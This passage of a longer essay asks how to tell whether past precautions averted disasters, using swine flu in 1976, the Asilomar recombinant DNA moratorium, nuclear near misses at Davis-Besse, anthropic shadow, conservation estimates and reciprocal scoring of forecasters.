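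The suspension also made much of the Victoria flu vaccine unavailable, because manufacturers had combined it with the swine flu vaccine. When Victoria flu broke out in a Miami nursing home in late January, Califano released the combined vaccine for people at high risk.

### Why the programme averted little

No epidemic arose among the roughly four-fifths of Americans who had not received the vaccine. They included nearly all children, who had been the main spreaders in earlier pandemics. Britain offered vaccine only to high-risk groups and kept a small stockpile, and it had no swine flu epidemic either. The only known human case in the United States that autumn without a direct link to pigs was in Missouri.

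The timing rules out the possibility that vaccinated people protected everyone else. Nobody outside trials was vaccinated until October, and by then the virus had gone more than seven months without spreading, including the southern hemisphere's winter. The comparison is also cleaner than the one between Italy and the United States over the Year 2000 bug, because vaccinating Americans does very little to protect people in Britain.

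An evaluator who knew only that an adviser had put the risk at 10%, and that no pandemic followed, could give the programme at most a 10% chance of having prevented one. The evidence from unvaccinated people reduces that almost to zero. It does not show whether the virus was incapable of spreading widely or failed to do so by chance. The Victoria strain may have crowded it out at Fort Dix, and the virus might have spread further in another camp. That uncertainty matters for judging the advisers, but it gives the vaccine no extra credit, because the vaccine arrived too late to affect whether the virus spread.

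### Making the vaccine and using it

The decision to make the vaccine is easier to defend than the decision to inject it. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in eggs, which they had to order within weeks to have it ready for the next winter, but injections could not start for months. At the March meeting Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked what evidence would make the government stockpile the vaccine instead of preparing to vaccinate everybody. Nobody answered him, and Sencer's memorandum treated production and vaccination as a single decision.

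Sencer had a serious argument against storing the vaccine until a new outbreak. People take two weeks to become immune after vaccination, and air travel could spread flu across the country before health workers had reached everybody. To see when this argument works, suppose a pandemic would kill 100,000 people, vaccinating 200 million people in advance would save 60,000 of them, and waiting for an outbreak would save only 40,000. These figures are invented, but the CDC later estimated that the vaccine killed 1 in 2 million recipients, which would mean 100 deaths among 200 million people.

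| Chance of a pandemic | Vaccinate everybody in advance | Store the vaccine and wait for an outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,900 lives saved on average | 3,990 saved |
| 0.1% | 40 lost | 40 saved |

With these figures, vaccinating in advance is better if the chance of a pandemic is above about 0.5%. The March plan to vaccinate everybody could therefore have been reasonable, even though going ahead in October could have been a mistake. Officials did not yet know the vaccine's death rate, but they knew that injecting 200 million people might reveal rare side effects.

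Albert Sabin, who had developed a polio vaccine and stood beside Ford at the announcement, wanted by June to store the vaccine and train volunteers to give it quickly. The CDC and most of its advisers rejected the idea. New York City made plans, took the money and largely waited. One state commissioner later claimed that his state could have vaccinated everybody within six weeks of a real emergency, but nobody tested that claim, and it was easy to make after no emergency had occurred.

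### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University combined DNA from a monkey virus that can cause cancer with DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg planned to put the combined DNA into living *E. coli* next. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, warned that the bacteria might escape and colonise people. Berg was annoyed, but he consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment.

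A year later Herbert Boyer described at a conference a much easier way of combining DNA from any two organisms, and scientists there asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the danger. The academy was slow to respond, as David Baltimore (2022) recalls in slides for a talk, so Berg called a few people, including Baltimore, and put together a committee. In July 1974 the committee asked scientists to stop certain kinds of experiment until an international conference could assess the risks.

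In *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), Katja Grace found that everybody observed this voluntary moratorium, including scientists who disagreed with it. She wrote the study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from artificial intelligence. People sometimes cite Asilomar as a case of scientists spotting a danger early and reducing it, and MIRI wanted to check whether this was true (MIRI, *New report*, 2015).

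The conference, held at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, ended the moratorium and recommended stricter precautions for experiments judged more dangerous. These included equipment and procedures to keep organisms inside the laboratory (physical containment) and bacteria weakened so that they should die outside it (biological containment). The most dangerous experiments remained off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which provided most of the funding, made similar rules a condition of its grants, and companies followed them voluntarily.

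The organisers intended to start with strict rules and relax them as they learned more. Twenty years later most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and good high schools taught some of them. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. Biologists had also discovered that organisms exchange DNA all the time in nature, so the new combinations were less unusual than they had seemed.

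Much of the reassurance about recombinant DNA came from ordinary research and a better understanding of nature. Experiments designed to measure the danger played a smaller part. The NIH sponsored a few, but Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, concluded that they left some of the main questions open.

### Did the scientists need to be so careful?

Grace concludes that the dangers were "close to non-existent", so the precautions probably averted no disaster. The people involved still disagree about whether they should have known this in 1975. Berg said 25 years later that they had overestimated the risks but were sensible to be careful when they had no data. He also told Grace that many of his colleagues think they should have known better. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, signed the call for a moratorium but soon changed his mind and came to regard the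 exercise as a mistake. Baltimore remained proud of it, partly because it involved the public in decisions about the research.

Berg recalled that most members of his committee thought there was little or no risk, but that none of them could say it was zero. Being unable to rule out a risk can justify a short pause if the possible harm is large enough, but it cannot justify every precaution, because hardly any risk is zero. Janet Mertz, a student in Berg's laboratory, gave up her part of the original experiment and said she would have done so even if the chance of danger were 1 in 10³⁰. At those odds, the expected toll of an accident that would kill a million people is 10⁻²⁴ deaths, which is too small to justify any effort.

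A precaution against a false alarm may also have been a poor one. Grace imagines dangerous organisms escaping about once a month, with safety rules that halve the chance of an outbreak. If the organisms cause stomach aches, the rules halve the problem, but if the first outbreak would destroy civilisation, they delay that by only about a month. The weakened bacteria were also hardier than scientists had believed. The geneticist George Church and his colleagues later showed that some could survive on the contents of broken wild *E. coli*. Their hardiness lowers the credit the precautions deserve, even on the assumptions of 1975, and makes it less likely that containment kept everybody safe.

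The rules did have another benefit. Many newcomers to the field had little training in handling microbes, and the rules forced them to learn. But some scientists lost time, and Watson complained of a delay of about two years. Baltimore also thought that worry about artificial organisms had drawn attention away from natural ones, which are more promising as weapons.

### The value of learning that a danger is small

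Finding out that a danger is small is valuable if it lets people drop a costly precaution. Suppose restrictions on a technology cost $10 million a year and would last 20 years if nobody studied the danger. If research shows after 5 years that the restrictions are unnecessary, it saves $150 million, minus its own cost. The researchers deserve credit for that saving even though they prevented no catastrophe.

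They deserve less if their own warning caused the restrictions, because they then ended a cost that they had created, and society spent $50 million more than it would have if they had kept quiet. The warning could still have been worthwhile given what was known at the time, because the research might have found a real danger.

Berg's committee falls somewhere between these cases. It asked for the moratorium, but Pollack and others had already raised the alarm. If it had not acted, outsiders might have imposed clumsier rules. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, banned some of the research for several months despite the NIH rules. The scientists' rules were easier to relax than a law would have been, so the scientists deserve some credit for how quickly the restrictions eased.

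In the swine flu case, officials had much of the reassuring information but did not use it. By June 1976 their surveillance had found no further outbreaks. This was very useful to New York City, which was waiting for evidence of a pandemic, but much less useful to the national programme, because its officials had never decided what would make them stop. In the case of embedded chips, the tests showing how rarely they would fail in 2000 came after people had already spent most of the money on checking them.

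### Signs of a false alarm

If people exposed to a hazard without protection stayed safe, the protection probably did not prevent a catastrophe. The evaluator has to check that they were exposed and that other people's protection did not also protect them. Almost nobody outside Fort Dix seems to have been exposed to the swine flu virus in 1976, so the health of unvaccinated Americans shows that there was no epidemic for the vaccine to stop, but not how deadly the virus would have been if it had spread.

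It is also reassuring when people relax a precaution and no harm follows, as with recombinant DNA. But they usually relax the rules for the safest activities first, so the early results are weak evidence about the most dangerous ones. If "hundreds of millions" of experiments means 300 million, the rule of three puts the risk of a disaster below about 1 in 100 million per experiment, averaged over mostly routine work. The record of accidents also does not measure the risk of deliberate misuse, which the conference had excluded from its agenda. After the fall of the Soviet Union, reports emerged that its scientists had used recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons.

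When a direct test for a hazard finds nothing, the result is strong evidence of a false alarm only if the test would probably have detected a real hazard. Suppose an evaluator gives a hazard a 10% probability of being real. A negative result from a test that would detect a real hazard 30% of the time lowers this only to about 7%, while a negative result from one that would detect it 95% of the time lowers it to about 0.6%. In 1976, no laboratory test could measure how dangerous the swine flu virus would be to people. The NIH experiments on recombinant DNA were safe to run only because they used a few chosen organisms, which limited what they could show about others.

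### Judging a precaution after the fact

Even when the evidence clearly points to a false alarm, the decision to take precautions may have been sound. People find this hard to accept because of outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew.

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, 1988) describes five experiments with undergraduates on whether a decision's outcome affects how people judge it. In some, participants read about medical decisions, such as whether to perform a risky heart operation. The doctor had the same information in both versions of a case, but the patient recovered in one and died in the other. Participants rated the doctor's thinking as better when the patient recovered, even though those who were asked said that outcomes should not affect their ratings. Outcomes can sometimes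 be useful evidence, because a doctor may have known something that the evaluator does not. Baron and Hershey guarded against this by making sure participants understood that they had all the relevant information.

In other experiments, which used gambles for money, participants learned what would have happened under the option the gambler rejected. They thought less of the gambler's reasoning if that option would have paid off. For someone who takes a precaution, the rejected option is to do nothing. The same bias should therefore make a precaution look foolish when doing nothing would have been fine, as in 1976, although Baron and Hershey did not test that case.

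CDC staff expected this kind of judgment before the programme began. One told Neustadt and Fineberg that the public would be angry if a pandemic came and would accuse the agency of crying wolf if it did not. Fear of blame also made storing the vaccine less attractive. Before the March decision, one official warned Sencer how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator. Outcome bias can therefore lead people to blame officials for reasonable precautions, but it can also lead officials to take excessive ones if they fear being blamed for a disaster more than for a false alarm.

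One way to reduce the bias is to ask whether a criticism would still hold if the catastrophe had come. The complaint that the government prepared for a pandemic that never arrived fails this test. Neustadt and Fineberg's main criticism was that the government should have made vaccine first and agreed in advance what evidence would trigger mass vaccination. This criticism does better on the test because such a plan, they argued, would have served the country well even if swine flu had returned.

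## Using near misses and partial failures as evidence

Swine flu did not spread beyond Fort Dix, but other hazards come much closer to catastrophe before they stop. A near miss is an event that could have become a catastrophe but did not. An evaluator can sometimes learn more about a risk from one near miss than from many years without incident.

Suppose a family moves to a house near a river. In a risky spot, 3 storms in 10 would flood the house, 3 would bring water to the doorstep, and 4 would do neither. In a safer spot, the numbers would be 1, 1 and 8. The family thinks the house is equally likely to be in either kind of spot, so it puts the chance of a flood in the next storm at 20%. If that storm leaves the doorstep dry, the estimate for later storms should fall to about 17%. If water reaches the doorstep and stops, the estimate should rise to 25%. The house did not flood in either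 case, so somebody who recorded only floods would treat the two storms alike.

### How precursor analysis works

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) routinely uses this kind of reasoning. In 1978 a committee reviewing an early study of reactor risk urged the NRC to make more use of operating records. The Three Mile Island accident followed in March 1979, and that summer the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the programme's main aim was to estimate the combined risk from all American nuclear plants rather than the risk from each one.

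The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes how the agency estimates the probability that an event at a nuclear plant would have become a serious accident. Plant operators report faults and unplanned shutdowns. Reviewers at Idaho National Laboratory screen out about 85% of the reports, and NRC analysts examine the rest. They work out which protections failed and which still worked, and adjust a computer model of the plant to match. The model includes event trees, which branch at each protection according to whether it works or fails. Multiplying the probabilities along a path through the tree gives the probability of that sequence. Adding the probabilities of all the sequences that end in damage to the reactor core gives the estimate.

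If an event such as a loss of outside electricity disrupted the reactor's operation, the analyst calculates the probability of core damage given that event. If safety equipment was out of order but was not needed during that time, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. A second analyst checks the work, and the plant's operator has 30 days to comment.

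### The hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse

The most recent significant precursor on the NRC's list, which runs to July 2024, occurred at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In early 2002, workers were repairing cracked nozzles in the lid of the reactor vessel when one nozzle came loose. Cooling water containing boric acid had probably been leaking there for six to eight years and had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel liner was holding in the pressure, which it was not designed to do. The workers found the hole by chance, according to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary of the lessons from the event.

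The operator later found two more faults. If the reactor had lost its cooling water through a break, pumps would have had to recirculate the spilled water from a sump at the bottom of the building. Loose paint and other debris could have clogged the sump's screen, and any debris that got through could have wrecked the high-pressure pumps. The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) covers the year before the discovery, when all three faults were present.

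| Protection | Condition | What the analysts assumed for the year |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor lid | Eaten through to the liner | Chance of a large break 3%, medium 1.5%, small 17% |
| Sump screen | Likely to collect debris | Chance of clogging 20% after a large break, 3% after a medium one, 0.3% after a small one |
| High-pressure pumps, when recirculating water | Badly designed for debris | Certain to fail after a small or medium break |
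| Low-pressure pumps and other emergency cooling | Working | Ordinary failure rates |

The most likely route to core damage began with a large break, which had a probability of about 0.026 before rounding. The sump would then have clogged with a probability of 0.2, and the pumps would have been unable to cope with a clogged sump with a probability of 0.8:

0.026 × 0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 0.004

Adding the other routes and subtracting the plant's ordinary risk gives about 0.006, or 6 chances in 1,000 of core damage.

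The faults were far more dangerous together than apart. The pump fault would have added about 3 in a million to the year's risk if the lid had been sound, but with the lid corroded, it raised the risk from about 600 to about 2,000 in a million, even before the analysts allowed for debris on the sump screen. Scoring each fault separately and adding the results would have missed most of this risk.

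### From near misses to an accident rate

Suppose a country runs 100 reactors for ten years, or 1,000 reactor-years, without any core damage. In that time there are three precursors, with conditional probabilities of core damage of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.0001. The expected number of accidents from these events is the sum of these probabilities, 0.0012. Dividing by 1,000 gives a risk of about 1.2 in a million per reactor-year.

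A thousand reactor-years without an accident can rule out only risks above about 3,000 in a million, by the rule of three. The precursor estimate is 2,500 times lower than that limit. The extra precision comes from the model of the plant, so it depends on how accurate the model is. The estimate also depends heavily on the worst event, and would have been 10.2 in a million if the analyst had given that event a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.001. It also leaves out any kind of accident that has not yet given a recognisable warning.

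Precursors can also show whether a risk is changing. The NRC lists seven significant precursors between May 1985 and February 1996, and only one in the 28 years after that. One of the seven was also at Davis-Besse, which lost feedwater in 1985. An operator's mistake and a stuck valve made the event worse, and it had about a 1 in 100 chance of ending in core damage. Counting meltdowns would not have revealed the decline in precursors, because American power reactors had no meltdowns in either period. The decline is good evidence that the plants became safer, but it does not show how much of the credit belongs to the regulator, the operators or better equipment.

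### What one protection is worth

The plants in these calculations have their protections in place, so the result estimates the residual risk, p1. To find what one protection contributes, the analyst reruns the model assuming that this protection always fails. Dividing the new risk by the old one gives the protection's "risk achievement worth".

Using its standard model, the NRC reports a "risk increase ratio" of 5 for the Davis-Besse sump. If the plant's risk was 10 in a million per year, it would have been 50 in a million without a working sump, so the sump's expected risk reduction was 40 in a million. Yet making the sump perfect would have reduced the risk by only about 0.02%, since the model already gave it a 1 in 20,000 chance of failing. A protection can therefore deserve a lot of credit even if it isn't worth spending more money to improve it.

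Protections that back each other up, like the government and the private companies that could each have repaired the power grid, have to be assessed together. Suppose an emergency occurs once in 1,000 reactor-years and either of two pumps can deal with it. Each pump fails one time in ten, independently of the other. The risk of an accident is 10 in a million per reactor-year with both pumps, 100 in a million with one, and 1,000 in a million with neither. Removing one pump at a time credits each with a reduction of 90 in a million, for a total of 180, but together they reduce the risk by 990 in a million.

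A protection is also worth more when others are weak. At Davis-Besse, a sump that was certain to fail would have added about 70 in a million to the year's risk if the lid had been sound, but with the corroded lid it would have raised the risk from about 2,000 to about 40,000 in a million. The NRC considered it unrealistic to assume that the sump was certain to fail and included these figures only for information, but they show why an evaluator has to say which other protections were working.

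### What can distort the figures

Protections that look separate may share a cause of failure. If some fault disables both pumps in 1 emergency out of 20, the risk in the example above rises from 10 in a million to about 60 in a million. Davis-Besse had two separate sets of emergency cooling equipment, but both needed water from the same sump, so one clogged screen could have stopped both.

The sump also shows how long a poor estimate can last. For years, analysts gave the sump credit based on a number that nobody had properly checked. A reactor study published in 1975 put the chance of clogging at 1 in a million, with hardly any explanation, and later models used 1 in 20,000. Using 2002 research on debris, the NRC estimated the chance at 60% for a typical large pipe break at Davis-Besse, even without the loose paint. The chance was lower for a break in the lid, where there was less fibrous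 insulation to wash into the sump.

Counts of near misses have a different weakness, because people report more of them when they become more careful. Suppose a factory has 20 near misses a year and its staff report 2. After a safety campaign there are only 10, but the staff report 6. The danger has halved, but reports have tripled. The NRC reduces this problem by requiring reports and calculating a probability for each serious event, but its methods have changed too. Since 2018 it has included earthquake risk in all its analyses of faulty equipment, and in 2020 it began to add high winds, so the same fault can now receive a higher score than before.

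People also disagree on what to count. Woodier and colleagues reviewed safety-critical industries including chemicals, rail, shipping and aviation. They found that these industries rarely used the term "near miss", and that researchers disputed whether "close call" and "precursor" meant the same thing.

Even people who agree on the facts can disagree about how close an event came to catastrophe. Engineers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory estimated that the liner at Davis-Besse, as workers found it, would have burst at between 2,700 and 3,300 pounds per square inch. The reactor normally ran at about 2,200. From those figures, they put the chance of a break during the year at only about 1 in 5,000. But nobody knew exactly how fast the hole had grown, and it might easily have been larger. When the engineers allowed for this, their estimate rose to about 1 in 5.

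These two answers differ because they hold different things fixed, as in the puzzle about Suzy and the bomb under her desk. Taking the hole as it was is enough to estimate how much danger the reactor was in on the day of the discovery. But an estimate of how dangerous it is to let a reactor leak for years should let the size of the hole vary, because the next one may not stop growing at the same point. The larger figure is therefore the right one for judging inspections, though it rests on experts' judgments about how such holes grow. The NRC's final figure for core damage ranged from about 3 to 30 in 1,000, depending on the assumptions about the hole.

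### How people react to a near miss

After a near miss, most people notice that nothing terrible happened and do not calculate anything. *Interpreting Near Misses*, a column published by AIHA, an association for workplace health specialists, compares safety precautions to snapping one's fingers to keep elephants away, because near misses look like false alarms until a disaster happens.

*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) begins with an experiment in which students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager. The manager's decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure, depending on which version participants read. Participants rated the manager with the near miss much the same as the successful one, and rated both significantly higher than the manager whose mission failed. Baron and Hershey had found the same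 outcome bias in judgments of doctors, but here it protected a manager whose project had survived by luck.

Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses also change what people do. Participants made decisions in a simulated Mars rover mission in which the rover's wheels could fail. In one experiment, everyone saw data about failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

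It is sometimes reasonable to feel somewhat safer after surviving a hazard, but a family living by a river should not feel safer because floodwater stopped at their door.

The way a near miss is described can reverse its effect on how much risk people take. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, gave people decisions about a house in the path of a hurricane, a Caribbean cruise that a hurricane might hit, and an oil rig facing a dangerous storm. They counted as near misses only cases where chance produced the good outcome, which excludes disasters that somebody averted by a heroic last-minute effort. People who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger of the next storm and took more risk. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened weakened this effect and made people more willing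 to protect themselves.

These experiments used invented situations, so participants did not face the consequences of a flood or an oil spill. Still, the pattern held across several hazards, and it matters for anyone assigning credit. A sceptic can describe the liner at Davis-Besse as proof that reactors have strength to spare, while a defender of stricter inspections can call it a narrow escape. Publishing the probability of core damage gives them both a number to discuss, but it may not be enough to bring them to agreement. According to an article on PreventionWeb, a site about disaster risk, people judge the same facts about costs and probabilities differently depending on the near misses they have experienced.

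### Catastrophes that leave nobody to evaluate them

People survive a reactor accident and can investigate it, but if an asteroid or a supervolcano had wiped out our ancestors, nobody would be here to record it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that survivors who estimate such risks from their own past will therefore underestimate them. A survey of old soldiers has a similar bias, because it leaves out everyone who died in battle.

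Their simplest model has a single possible catastrophe. Let c be its probability and s the probability that observers exist afterwards if it happens. Among all the worlds that still have observers, the share with the catastrophe in their past is:

cs / (1 − c + cs)

Imagine 1,000 planets, each with a probability c = 0.5 of being struck by the catastrophe and, if struck, a probability s = 0.1 of still having observers afterward. The catastrophe strikes 500 planets and leaves observers on 50 of them, while the other 500 escape. Of the 550 planets with observers, only 50, or 9%, have a scar, although the catastrophe struck half of all planets. Survivors who take the frequency of scars as the risk will, on average, underestimate it by a factor of more than five, and this factor grows without limit as s approaches zero.

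In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the conclusion. He accepts that nobody could find such a catastrophe in their own past, but denies that this biases estimates from the historical record the way leaving out the dead biases a survey of soldiers.

An example with larger numbers shows how the bias can disappear. Suppose there are 1,000 dangerous planets, where c is 0.5, and 1,000 safer ones, where c is 0.05. Both kinds have an s of 0.1, and observers do not know which kind they live on.

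| | Dangerous planets | Safer planets |
|---|---|---|
| Struck, with no observers left | 450 | 45 |
| Struck, with observers left | 50 | 5 |
| Never struck | 500 | 950 |

Observers who find no scar must be on one of the 1,450 planets that were never struck. Of these, 500 are dangerous, so the observers should put the probability that theirs is dangerous at 34%. The bottom row and this probability would be the same if the catastrophe killed nobody, so its deadliness doesn't make the empty record any less reassuring.

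Someone who believes in the shadow can object that this count treats the observers' survival as evidence. If the observers take their existence for granted, they should compare only inhabited planets. Among these, 91% of the dangerous planets and over 99% of the safer ones have an unscarred past, so observers who start at 50% should lower the probability that their planet is dangerous only to 48%.

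So the argument depends on whether people may count their own survival as evidence. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen and finds that they have all missed. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. By the same reasoning, people can learn something from their planet's survival, which favours Teruji Thomas's side. The case is less clear if the universe is so large that somebody was bound to survive somewhere, because philosophers disagree about how surprised any particular survivor should then be.

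Few protective efforts depend on settling this question, because the anthropic shadow is strong only where a catastrophe would probably have left no one to evaluate them. A flu pandemic, a reactor accident and even most nuclear wars would leave many people to record what happened.

Smaller events of the same kind are useful evidence about hazards that could kill everyone, whether or not observers also count their own survival as evidence. In the table, observers who find a scar should put the probability that their planet is dangerous at 91% if they count their survival and at 95% if they do not. For asteroids, astronomers can also count craters on the Moon, where the impacts would not have killed any observers.

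## Asking experts and auditing records where no test or model will do

Many hazards leave no record that can be counted like the Moon's craters, and there may also be no test to run and no model as well supported as ozone chemistry. In those cases, an evaluator can ask experts what would have happened without the protective effort, or audit the records of those who claim the credit.

### How many extinctions did conservation prevent?

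In *How many bird and mammal extinctions has recent conservation action prevented?*, Bolam, Mair and colleagues (2021) asked experts which species would have died out by 2020 if all conservation work had stopped in 1993.

Bolam and colleagues began with every species of bird and mammal. They kept those that the Red List, an international register of threatened species, had classed as endangered or worse since 1993 and that had at some point fallen below 250 mature individuals. This left 368 birds and 263 mammals. They then removed species that faced no continuing threat or had received no help, leaving 48 birds and 25 mammals. After specialists had reviewed the information on each species, 39 birds and 21 mammals remained. The team assumed that conservation had not saved any of the excluded species.

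For each species on the final list, the evaluators (28 for birds and 26 for mammals) received population figures, a description of the threats and the conservation work, and a summary of the main arguments that it would have died out without that work. Working alone and anonymously, each evaluator gave the lowest plausible, highest plausible and best estimates of the probability that the species would have died out. They then saw the group's results, discussed every species in conference calls and could privately revise their figures. Researchers call this procedure a Delphi exercise.

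Bolam and colleagues took the median of the best estimates for each species. They treated species that had at some point survived only in captivity as certain successes, because they would have gone extinct without captive breeding.

| | Birds | Mammals |
|---|---|---|
| Had survived only in captivity | 6 | 3 |
| Median estimate of at least 90% | 15 | 4 |
| Median estimate between 50% and 90% | 11 | 9 |
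| Extinctions prevented | 21–32 | 7–16 |

The lower totals include only the first two rows, and the higher totals include all three. Adding birds and mammals together gives 28 to 48 extinctions prevented. Another 15 bird and mammal species died out in the period, or probably did, so without conservation there would have been 43 to 63 extinctions, or 2.9 to 4.2 times as many.

This range is not a margin of error. Suppose ten species each had a 60% chance of dying out without help. The method would give a range of 0 to 10 extinctions prevented by conservation, although the expected number is 6. If each chance were 40%, it would give zero, although the expected number is 4. Adding up the probabilities avoids this problem. When Bolam and colleagues did so, they got 32.9 birds and 15.9 mammals, which is close to the top of their range.

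Conservation may only have postponed an extinction that it seems to have prevented. The vaquita, a porpoise, is among the species the experts thought conservation had kept alive, but only six were known to remain in September 2018.

### Can anybody check the experts?

All the evaluators co-wrote the study, and many worked for conservation organisations. They may share assumptions about how quickly small populations die out or how well conservation works. Anonymous estimates stop people from deferring to a senior colleague, but they do not help if everybody learned the same theory. The summaries may have made this worse, because they presented the case that each species would have died out. To test that case, an evaluator would give equal space to the best argument that the species would have survived.

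Bolam and colleagues held two calls for birds and two for mammals, with largely different people on each. Using only the second calls' estimates would have moved just five species across the 50% line. Comparing the calls helps check whether a few persuasive speakers swayed the discussion, but it doesn't test beliefs that all the evaluators held.

The study left out species that conservationists had helped before they became so rare, and *Biocultural aspects of species extinctions* calls its total "almost certainly an underestimate" for this reason. The total may be too low even if the experts were too pessimistic about the species they did consider, because we can't assume that the two errors cancel out.

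Researchers can test that pessimism by looking at rare species that nobody helped. *Inevitable fates?* identified 141 birds and mammals whose wild populations fell below 50 after 1950, and 61 of them had received no conservation attention. If many unaided species recovered, the experts should lower their estimates. The comparison would need care, because conservationists may choose to help the species in most danger or those easiest to save.

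Researchers can also rely more on records. *Measuring trends in extinction risk* compares the Red List's actual history with a version that leaves out the improvements due to conservation. Species changed category 928 times between 1980 and 2008. Only 68 of these changes were improvements, but conservation caused all but four of them. Without conservation, the overall decline would have been at least a fifth faster. Somebody still has to judge what caused each improvement, and the method doesn't count cases where conservation kept a species' status from getting worse.

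Interested parties produce many of the available estimates. *Extinction and the U.S. Endangered Species Act* (Greenwald, Suckling and colleagues, 2019) estimated that the law had prevented about 291 extinctions since 1973. All four researchers worked for the Center for Biological Diversity, which campaigns to protect endangered species. That does not make the figure wrong, but nobody can check it against an America without the law.

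Ordinary forecasts are easier to check, often with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, this is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose an expert gives a parrot a 90% chance of dying out without help and a 10% chance with it. Conservationists help the parrot and it survives. The second forecast scores 0.1², or 0.01, which is very good, but the first cannot be scored because the parrot was helped. An expert who had said 20% for the first forecast would get the same score, so the method does not penalize experts for exaggerating the danger.

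Researchers can also ask forecasters for two predictions, one if people act and one if they do not, and score whichever applies. This can be misleading too. Suppose an epidemic will cause either 100,000 or 400,000 deaths, and requiring masks would prevent a fifth of them. If the government will require masks only in the worse epidemic, a good forecaster will predict 320,000 deaths with the rule and 100,000 without it. Both forecasts are right, but subtracting one from the other makes the rule appear to cause 220,000 deaths, when it would prevent 80,000 in the worse epidemic.

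### Rewarding forecasters for predicting each other

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) described this problem in *Reciprocal Scoring* and proposed a way round it. They ask two panels of forecasters to imagine that the government adopts a policy immediately and that nothing else changes at first, so the forecasters need not guess when a government would adopt it. Since nobody will ever learn the true answer, they reward each forecaster for predicting the other panel's median answer. The panels cannot communicate, and their members have good records in earlier forecasting contests.

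A forecaster who expects the other panel to research the question carefully should do the same, because the truth is the best guide to what careful people will conclude. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* compares the truth to a Schelling point, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it. But forecasters can also collect the prize by all answering zero, if each expects the others to do so. Karger and colleagues show that this cannot last if the forecasters know that at least one of them always works hard and that everyone who works hard will reach the same answer. The second condition is hard to meet, because people often study the same evidence carefully and still disagree.

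Karger and colleagues first tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In early June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online predicted figures for 30 June, such as the price of oil, the temperature in New York and the number of new Covid-19 cases in India. One group competed for prizes for accuracy. Another competed to come closest to the predictions of a panel of "superforecasters", people who had done exceptionally well in an earlier tournament. A third group knew that its prizes would go to people chosen at random.

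The median score, where lower is better, was −0.53 for the group rewarded for accuracy, −0.52 for the group predicting the panel and −0.34 for the group with random prizes. The first two are too close to tell apart, and both are significantly better than the third. On a second measure, which also accounted for people's stated uncertainty, the group predicting the panel did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy. The paper is a preprint that had not been peer reviewed. It is good evidence that the reward makes people take more care, but weaker evidence that they can answer questions about worlds that never existed.

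In summer 2020, Karger and colleagues used the method for such questions. Two teams of a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19 as things stood and under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams worked separately but ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. They expected a combination of compulsory masks, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to prevent the most deaths, more than 40,000 that year.

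The forecasts of deaths as things stood could be checked, and they were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the country reported almost 379,000. The median for 2021 was about 110,000, but the country had already reported almost 317,000 by the end of September. The teams' close agreement about the policies gave no sign of this error. If they had expected a larger epidemic, they would probably also have expected the policies to save more lives.

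Reciprocal scoring cannot correct a mistake that both panels share. Suppose two panels of conservationists believe that a rare bird has a 90% chance of dying out without help, but the evidence supports 40%. Each panel predicts the other perfectly and earns the full reward. A forecaster who notices the mistake loses money by reporting it, unless the other panel is likely to notice it too.

Choosing panels with different assumptions would help reveal such a mistake. Karger and colleagues mention a proposal to have forecasters predict the views of four rival schools of thought about China. For the Year 2000 bug, forecasters could have predicted the views of a panel of programmers and a panel of "Pollyannas", the sceptics who favoured fixing systems only when they failed. A large gap between the panels would stop an evaluator from mistaking one side's consensus for the truth, though it would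 not show which side was right. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest using reciprocal scoring to compare ways of reducing risks to humanity's survival, where a shared mistake could go unnoticed for decades.

### The fifty-four terrorist plots

When someone claims to have stopped particular catastrophes, an auditor can examine each case instead of asking experts to imagine what would otherwise have happened. An American surveillance agency made such a claim in 2013.

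That June, newspapers began to publish documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA). The documents revealed that the NSA was using Section 215 of the Patriot Act to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, though not what people said. Under a different law, the agency also read the emails and listened to the calls of foreigners abroad.

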